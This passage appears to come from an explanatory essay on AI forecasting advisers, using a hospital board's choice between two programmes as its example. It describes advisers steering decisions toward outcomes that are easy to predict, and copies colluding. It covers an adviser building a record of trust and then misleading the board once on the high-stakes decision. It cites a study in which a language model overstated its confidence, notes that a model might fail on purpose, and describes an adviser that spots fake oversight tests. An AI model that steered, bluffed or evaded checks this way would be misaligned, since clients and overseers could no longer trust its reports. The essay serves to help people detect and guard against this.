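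Models that trained alone became the most accurate on whichever option the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. Models that trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on both kinds of accuracy, and the decision-maker did significantly better. In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and more completely than removing the reward for it.

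These results show that when the training signal passes directly through the decision, the incentive can produce the behaviour and competition can prevent it. They don't show how often ordinary training produces the behaviour.

### When the advisers know different things

The theorem assumes that every adviser knows the true chances. If one knows less, the other again has a stake in the choice, because it does best by steering the group towards the option its competitor understands least. Suppose the second adviser knows little and says 50% for A and 52% for B, while the first knows that the true figures are 60% and 5%. If the first is honest, the group adopts A and the first expects to win by only 0.01. If it reports 4% for A, the group adopts B because of the second adviser's 52%, and the first expects to win by 0.22.

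Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but they may have no incentive to report honestly. If each copy predicts that the other will give the same answer as its own, whatever that answer is, its expected score is zero for any report.

Two advisers whose scores add up to zero can't both gain score by colluding, but they may have other interests that make collusion a danger. If the maker of both advisers also sells programme B, both could inflate their prediction for B to 70% and neither would lose. Either could win by giving a more accurate prediction, but copies of one model may not do so. With three or more advisers, two could also collude against the third.

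### Oesterheld's objections

When Hudson first published the idea, Caspar Oesterheld, the co-author of the shares result, pointed out that having two advisers allows a simpler method. The group could pay one adviser in shares to recommend a programme, and pay the other by an ordinary scoring rule to forecast the results of whatever the first recommends. The forecaster has no influence over the choice, so it is safe to score it on accuracy. The method still works if the two advisers know different things.

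Hudson replied that the first adviser's pay requires the decision-maker to specify what it values, which competitive scoring doesn't. Anyone who could specify their values properly might as well train an AI system to pursue them directly. Oesterheld answered that the decision-maker can wait for the result and then judge how good that one outcome is, without writing anything down beforehand. Under Hudson's method it has to compare whole sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities, which Oesterheld thought people would find much harder. Relying on that comparison would also give advisers a reason to look for options whose forecasts merely look attractive.

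Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the likely consequences than to let a formula choose. Oesterheld replied that either method allows this.

He later conceded that Hudson's method has the advantage of working for decision-makers that care, for example, mostly about the worst case, while shares work only for those that maximise an average. He didn't consider this very important, but it might be for the hospital group, since a board may well accept a few more expected strokes in return for a smaller risk of a disastrous year. However, Oesterheld's version can handle advisers that know different things, as they nearly always will in practice.

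### Forecasts that change the event

So far the adviser has affected the outcome only through the group's choice. A forecast can also change the event by itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system announces the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

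f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three announcements turn out to be right once people have heard them: 10%, 60% and 90%. Researchers call these *fixed points*. The table also includes two announcements that are not fixed points.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
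| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that maximised its score would announce that a run was certain. The announcement would make a run almost certain, so the forecast would be slightly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once announced. In their simulations with the Brier rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022) finds that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

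In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% triggers care that cuts the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% means no extra care and a risk of 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score. The patient then gets no extra care, and the expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with about 0.42 for a forecast of 71%, which triggers the care that would probably save the patient's life.

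The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. That removes the direct effect but brings back Othman and Sandholm's problem. A single forecaster now does best by forecasting 90% without care and a higher figure with it, which makes care look harmful. Its expected score is 0.09 for the patients who go without care, and would have been 0.16 if they had received it. Hudson recommends competing forecasters for this reason.

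### How a trained model could learn to steer

A developer need not intend any of this. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its own influence:

- The model may consider several possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers might build in this kind of search, or it might emerge from training.
- Something other than the ordinary step-by-step adjustment of the model may select for it. A company might train many models and keep the best scorers, or customers might switch to the adviser with the best record.
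- A model that has trained only on past events may carry its habits over to live advice, and realise that its answers now make a difference.
- Future developers may use training methods that don't work by gradual adjustment at all.

Selection by customers seems the most likely of these with today's systems. If two advisers were equally knowledgeable but one happened to prefer options with predictable results, that adviser's Brier score would average about 0.05 on decisions like the hospital's, against 0.24 for the other. After roughly ten decisions, it would look clearly better.

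The result also depends on the training method, and Treutlein and Hudson compare two. In the first, the developer adjusts each forecast towards what actually happened, ignoring any effect the forecast had on the event. This leads to fixed points. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% drifts towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts towards 90%. The system ends up forecasting honestly, but it may have caused the bank run it forecasts. In the second, the system tries out different forecasts, and the developer reinforces whichever scored best. This leads towards the 100% announcement. An automated search for the training settings that give the best scores can have the same effect without anyone noticing.

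Turtel and colleagues reinforced high-scoring answers when they compared scoring rules. This is harmless on questions about past events, because no answer could change what had happened. The same method would reward steering users towards predictable options if a company applied it to live advice, where each answer can lead to a different outcome.

There is little evidence from real language models. Hudson's experiments used small networks in an invented world, and Hudson names tests with real data as a next step. Nobody appears to have shown a commercial system recommending an option because its result was easier to forecast. Standard forecasting tests such as ForecastBench could hardly reveal this, because the forecasts don't affect the events. The nearest case in practice may be that, under a logarithmic penalty on stated confidence, a model could do best by failing on purpose, because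 it can very easily predict a failure it causes. This led the MIT researchers to prefer a Brier penalty.

### Signs an overseer could look for

The hospital group can ask its adviser about the same decision in separate sessions, giving a different target each time. An honest adviser's figures favour A whether the target is 320 strokes or 350. If the adviser makes B look better at 320 and A look better at 350, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

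The group can also vary how it uses the forecasts. In one session, it tells the adviser that it will adopt whichever programme has the better forecast. In another, it draws lots first and tells the adviser that the draw has already picked A. An honest adviser gives A about 60% both times. One that is protecting its score might give 4% in the first session, but has to give 60% in the second because the group will now score that forecast. The group should carry out the draw for real, perhaps at a few clinics, because an adviser that detects a fake draw may forecast honestly only during the test.

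Over many clients, an overseer could compare the forecasts for rejected options with results from places that adopted them anyway. Even an honest adviser's forecasts for rejected options will be somewhat too pessimistic, because clients tend to reject the options that a forecast happened to underrate. Steering would concentrate the pessimism on options whose true chances were close to 50%.

When publishing a forecast might change the outcome, the adviser's client could seal a random half of the forecasts until the outcomes are known. If the published half scores much better, publication is probably changing events. This could happen even if the adviser isn't steering them, but the published record would still overstate how well the adviser can predict events.

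## Whether a good record justifies trust in high-stakes advice

Suppose the hospital's adviser has passed these checks and, over a year, has also given the group near-certain answers to 200 routine questions, such as whether a clinic would run out of a common drug the next month. All 200 answers were right. The board has to decide how much this record should count when the adviser recommends a programme for 10,000 patients.

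The adviser could still fail the board through lack of skill, since knowing when a clinic will run out of a drug has little to do with predicting strokes over five years. Its aims could also differ from the board's, because its maker earns a secret commission from A's supplier or because training left it with goals that nobody intended. Such an adviser could answer small questions honestly for years and mislead the board once, on the decision that matters to those aims. A good record is much weaker protection against dishonesty than against ignorance, because a dishonest adviser can choose where to make its mistakes.

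### When it pays to spend a reputation

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unclear. Promises don't establish credibility, so the adviser has to earn it by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An adviser with bad motives has a reason to do the same, because people who trust it will follow its later advice. At some point the adviser may benefit more if it decides to "cash in" on its reputation by misleading them.

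Suppose the maker earns $1,000 each time the group consults the adviser and expects 200 more consultations, worth $200,000 in all. If misleading advice would certainly be discovered and end the relationship, the maker gains by misleading the group only when doing so would earn it more than $200,000. Misleading the group about next month's drug supplies would earn far less than that, but a commission on five years of drugs for 10,000 patients might exceed it. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the threshold falls to $20,000. The threshold also falls as fewer consultations remain, and it reaches zero at the last one.

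A large company has more to lose. With 500 such clients, all of whom would leave after a scandal, its threshold would be $100 million if exposure were certain. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) shows that a patient player can secure a high payoff by becoming known for honesty, provided the people it deals with are unsure which actions are open to it. Without that uncertainty, its payoff may be low. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once* (2020), Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that leaders in a joint investment game held back potentially profitable advice to invest so that followers would believe them later.

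Dishonest advisers are much less likely to be exposed when honest advisers are often wrong too. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is unreliable. In their model, opportunists can manipulate share prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out, because each false announcement might have been an honest mistake.

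One failed stroke forecast would also not be enough to expose a dishonest adviser to the hospital. Suppose the board sees a 10% chance that the adviser is hiding a commission and privately gives programme A 5%, not the 60% it stated. If the register then lists 340 strokes, the forecast has failed. An honest 60% forecast also fails 40% of the time, so the failure is only 95/40, or about 2.4, times as likely if the adviser lied. That raises the board's suspicion from 10% to 21%. It would take three such failures to make dishonesty more likely than not, and at five years each, that could take 15 years.

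In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that report how confident they are. For each task, a user either pays the agent a fee or does the work herself, which costs more but always succeeds. Agents vary in capability, and some report their true confidence while others report whatever earns the most fees. The user learns how an agent performs only when she hires it.

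In this model, agents cannot all stay honest. If users believed that all agents were honest, they would put every failure down to bad luck, and an agent could then bluff without losing their trust. Reputation restrains a strategic agent if one failure would lose it the user's trust and it cares enough about later fees. An agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure does best to claim high confidence on every task. An agent may therefore have the most reason to bluff the users who trust it most.

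The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game raised its overconfidence from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the reports measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent misreports its confidence would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The model was playing a role with explicit payoffs, so it may behave differently in ordinary use, though companies that make commercial AI systems do earn more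 when people rely on those systems.

### What 200 correct answers prove

If the board starts with a 10% suspicion that the adviser would mislead it on the big decision, the odds of dishonesty are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of the adviser's 200 correct answers gives the updated odds. That ratio depends entirely on how the board thinks honest and dishonest advisers behave on easy questions.

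| Errors on easy questions | Suspicion after 200 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither kind makes any | 10% |
| Dishonest advisers err on 1%, honest ones never | 1.5% |
| Honest advisers err on 1%, dishonest ones never | 45% |

If honest and dishonest advisers answer alike, a correct record is equally likely from either, so 200 correct answers, or even 20,000, leave the board's estimated chance of dishonesty at 10%. If a dishonest adviser errs 1% of the time, it has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting all 200 right, so a perfect record is good evidence of honesty. That might apply to an adviser that can't resist small gains. But an adviser that is building trust in order to exploit it has good reason to be careful, perhaps more careful than an honest one that sometimes answers in a hurry. If it is more careful, a perfect record should make the board more suspicious.

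The 200 answers can't show which row applies, because all three rows assume the same record. The board needs questions that a dishonest adviser would want to answer differently from an honest one, and easy questions about drug supplies are the least likely to do this. The 200 answers are better evidence of skill than of honesty, but only of skill at easy questions, and even a forecaster with no knowledge can pass some calibration tests.

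People may give such records more credit than they deserve. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the right answer on the first four questions, and they learned after each one that it had been right. On the fifth, it sometimes argued for a wrong answer and still persuaded participants at a rate well above chance. Only 24 people were in that position, but a run of good advice followed by bad advice is close to the board's situation.

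The study also found that people needed outside feedback to tell good assistants from bad ones. With feedback, they followed the consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one persuaded them no more often. A board waiting until 2032 for its stroke count is in much the same position as the people without feedback.

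### Honest advisers with a reputation to protect

Judging an adviser by its record can also make an honest adviser less honest. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decision-maker who faces two similar decisions in turn with the same adviser. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, and a bad one always pushes in one direction. After each decision, the decision-maker learns the truth and revises its opinion of the adviser.

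Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser recommends programme A whatever the evidence. Before any advice, the two programmes are equally likely to be the better one, and an honest adviser's evidence points to the better one 90% of the time.

| Advice | Better programme | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 11% |
| A | B | 53% |
| B | Either | 0% |

An honest adviser that recommends A loses a little of the board's trust even if A turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would always have recommended A. Recommending B shows that it isn't biased, even if B turns out to be worse. An adviser that wants the board to listen next year therefore has a reason to recommend B even when its evidence favours A. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about its later influence, its advice carries no information. The same concern also discourages biased advisers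 from pushing their favourite option and helps the board recognise them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the case.

An AI system that keeps no memory between clients and plans nothing beyond the conversation has no such motive of its own. Its maker might still produce the same behaviour by training out any answer that makes customers suspect bias. The board can reduce the pressure by judging the adviser on its forecasts as well as on which programme it favoured. A biased adviser can recommend A without evidence, but it would find it harder to predict accurately how many patients will still be taking their drugs after a year.

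### Skill outside the tested range

An honest adviser may still know too little about a subject to give good advice. Before deferring to a forecaster, some people who work on AI risk want to see a good record in the exact subject of the question, because people who reason well about their own field often hold strange views about others. Without such a record, they would still defer in a field such as mathematics, where mistakes are easy to expose and only accurate people advance. They might also defer to an adviser whose arguments regularly change their minds and hold up, or to one that is far more intelligent than they are and probably honest. By these standards, a superforecaster's record in geopolitics is little reason to defer to them on AI.

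Under the strict view, there would be nobody to consult on many important questions. How AI will change a country in twenty years depends on technology, regulation and how fast businesses adopt new tools, and nobody has a tested record in all of these. People often decide to rely on their own judgement instead, though they usually have no record either. It is more useful for the client to start with the general forecaster's figure and adjust it as evidence comes in about who has done better on the most similar questions.

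Scott Alexander's use of AI forecasters on a question he cared about shows how hard it is to apply either rule consistently. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he asked two commercial systems how likely the United States and China are to agree a treaty that slows AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1%, and one from a start-up called Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and effort into bringing about such a treaty. He decided that the question was not one AI forecasters are likely to be good at, and he kept his hopes. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

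His reason has some support, because AI experts have made better predictions about AI than superforecasters before. But the question is partly about diplomacy between two governments, where good forecasters have their best record. He also drew the boundary after seeing the answers. If both systems had given 40%, he would probably have quoted them. A client can avoid this by writing down, before asking, which subjects and time spans it will trust the adviser on.

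Agreement between the two systems adds little if they share models and sources. The same applies to Alexander's question about respiratory infections, where FutureSearch's 7% was close to Preseen's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%. Even a correct 1% forecast may not settle what his movement should do, because a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth a lot of money. A forecast of how much the campaign raises that chance would be more useful.

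The hospital board can discount the adviser's figures according to how likely it thinks the adviser's skill is to carry over from next quarter's clinic results to five years of strokes. Suppose it puts this chance at 70% and otherwise expects no difference in strokes between the programmes. It should then expect A to prevent about 25 strokes instead of 35. At the group's rate of two falls to a stroke, 25 strokes are equivalent to about 50 falls. If trials have firmly established A's 60 extra falls, the board should choose B. A would be the better choice only if the board were at least 86% confident that the adviser's skill carries over.

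### How a record can look better than the forecaster

Even if the skill does carry over, the record may overstate it. Besides padding a record with easy questions, a company can publish selectively, which is harder for a client to notice. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of its system in a trial where luck typically moves a Brier score by 0.01. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.019 better than its true ability, and the company may publish only that result. The 0.019 difference is larger than the gap between the two leading models in FutureSearch's test.

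*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender that manages its public credibility score when some of the feedback never appears. An AI company is in a similar position if clients who got bad advice on private decisions keep quiet while those who did well write testimonials.

Lucky records are also more likely to be noticed. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, a gambler who keeps betting until the money is gone or has reached $2 million has about one chance in 57,000 of succeeding. If a million people tried, about 17 would succeed, and those are the ones a journalist would hear about. Alexander believes the founder. Hundreds of separate winning bets would be much harder to explain by luck than a few large ones, but a listener can't tell from the total which happened.

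A forecaster's rank can change a lot between tournaments. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and was fortieth partway through the summer one. Two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were there again in the summer, so skill clearly matters. Still, a client who hired Preseen's bot in June because of its spring result could not have counted on it doing as well in the summer.

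A company can also replace its model overnight without changing the product's name. Alexander expects AI forecasters to benefit from being standard products that anybody can cite, as they would cite the election forecaster Nate Silver, but Silver is the same person from one election to the next. If a model's record has lowered the board's suspicion from 10% to 1.5%, and there is an even chance that its replacement is as unknown as a completely new system, the suspicion goes back up to almost 6%. Small changes, such as a different search tool or set of instructions, can also change the forecasts.

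Long-range records are the hardest to build, because no model is likely to stay in use long enough to accumulate five-year results. The group could ask the maker to run the old and new versions together for three months on the same live questions, then compare their answers without waiting for outcomes. If the answers are almost identical, much of the old record still applies to the new version. If not, the group can see on which subjects they differ. Even if the two versions give the same answers to all these questions, they could still differ on the high-stakes question for which the group needs advice.

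### Keeping a better record

The most basic safeguard is to register every prediction before its outcome is known. An independent body could store each question with its probability, its date and the exact version of the system, along with questions the adviser declined to answer. For private decisions, the maker could publish a cryptographic fingerprint that hides the forecast at the time but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. Registration makes it harder to drop failures, provided the maker must also list every name it has used to enter predictions. It doesn't stop a maker from filling the register with easy questions.

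Clients should therefore separate the record by subject and by how far ahead the predictions were made, though this leaves small samples. A record of 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten subjects and four time spans has 25 in each group. Even if all 25 gave a probability of 60%, the client would have a good chance of noticing an error only if the true rate were about 85%. Combining neighbouring groups, such as strokes and heart attacks, gives larger samples, but again assumes that skill in one subject carries over to another.

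The record can also give more weight to predictions with more at stake, so that a hundred correct forecasts about drug supplies don't outweigh one disastrous forecast about strokes. But very unequal weights leave little evidence. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If 199 predictions have a weight of 1 and the stroke prediction has a weight of 1,000, the result is about 1.4. The group would in effect be judging the adviser on one event, which chance could easily have decided. This small effective size accurately reflects how little anyone knows about the adviser's high-stakes advice, and learning more requires more high-stakes predictions.

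Limiting the stakes directly may work better against a dishonest adviser. If the group adopts A at four clinics, then at ten more, and only then everywhere, the commission at each early stage may be too small for the adviser to risk its reputation over. The group also gets some feedback between stages. But the last stage is still the largest, and an adviser that can plan ahead could give honest advice until then.

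The most informative predictions are those on which the adviser and the decision-maker disagree. Suppose the group's managers had written down their own answers to the 200 routine questions and had differed from the adviser on only 20. The other 180 would give no evidence about whether the adviser improves on the managers' judgement. If the adviser had been right on 15 of the 20, that would be fairly good evidence even from so few questions, because a coin would do as well only about 2% of the time. Here the adviser got all 20 right, which is stronger evidence.

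Disagreements between the adviser and the client also help in checking the adviser's honesty, because misleading advice does harm only when it changes what the client does. But managers who know little about a subject may disagree with the adviser for poor reasons, and predicting drug supplies better than they do is weak evidence that the adviser is right about the choice between A and B. An adviser that learns which answers the managers will check most closely can be careful only on those.

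### Testing whether people notice bad advice

Besides examining the adviser's record, we can test the people who rely on its advice. In the exercise mentioned with one-year forecasts, a team deliberately makes an AI system's advice subtly misleading. Reviewers then receive a mix of misleading and honest advice without knowing which is which. The organisers record how often the reviewers notice something wrong, and how much worse their decisions become when they don't.

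Suppose the hospital's reviewers catch 80% of the misleading advice in such a test and wrongly flag 10% of the honest advice. If the board's suspicion was 10% before they examined the adviser's real recommendation, it should fall to about 2.4% if they find nothing wrong and rise to 47% if they flag it. A suspicion of 47% is reason enough to get a second opinion before treating 10,000 patients. Unlike the 200 easy answers, this check bears on the decision that a dishonest adviser would want to influence.

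These figures assume that the real adviser misleads people no more skilfully than the test team did. A capable AI system may well be better at it, so the value of a good result depends on how skilled the test team was. Reviewers may also be more alert in a test than in routine work. Testing advice on five-year questions would mean waiting five years to see whose decisions were worse, so a board has to use questions that resolve within a year or so, or old cases the reviewers don't know.

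A bad result is easier to interpret. If the team regularly fools the reviewers, a dishonest adviser probably could too, even on next month's questions, in a rare, high-stakes situation that it could recognise. The board could make its real decision harder to recognise by mixing it with a dozen realistic invented ones that involve similar sums of money and numbers of patients. An adviser that can't tell which is real must either mislead the board on many of them, which increases the chance that a reviewer notices, or give up most of its chances to profit. This works only if the invented decisions are convincing, and an adviser with access to the group's budget and correspondence would probably know which programme the group was about to buy.
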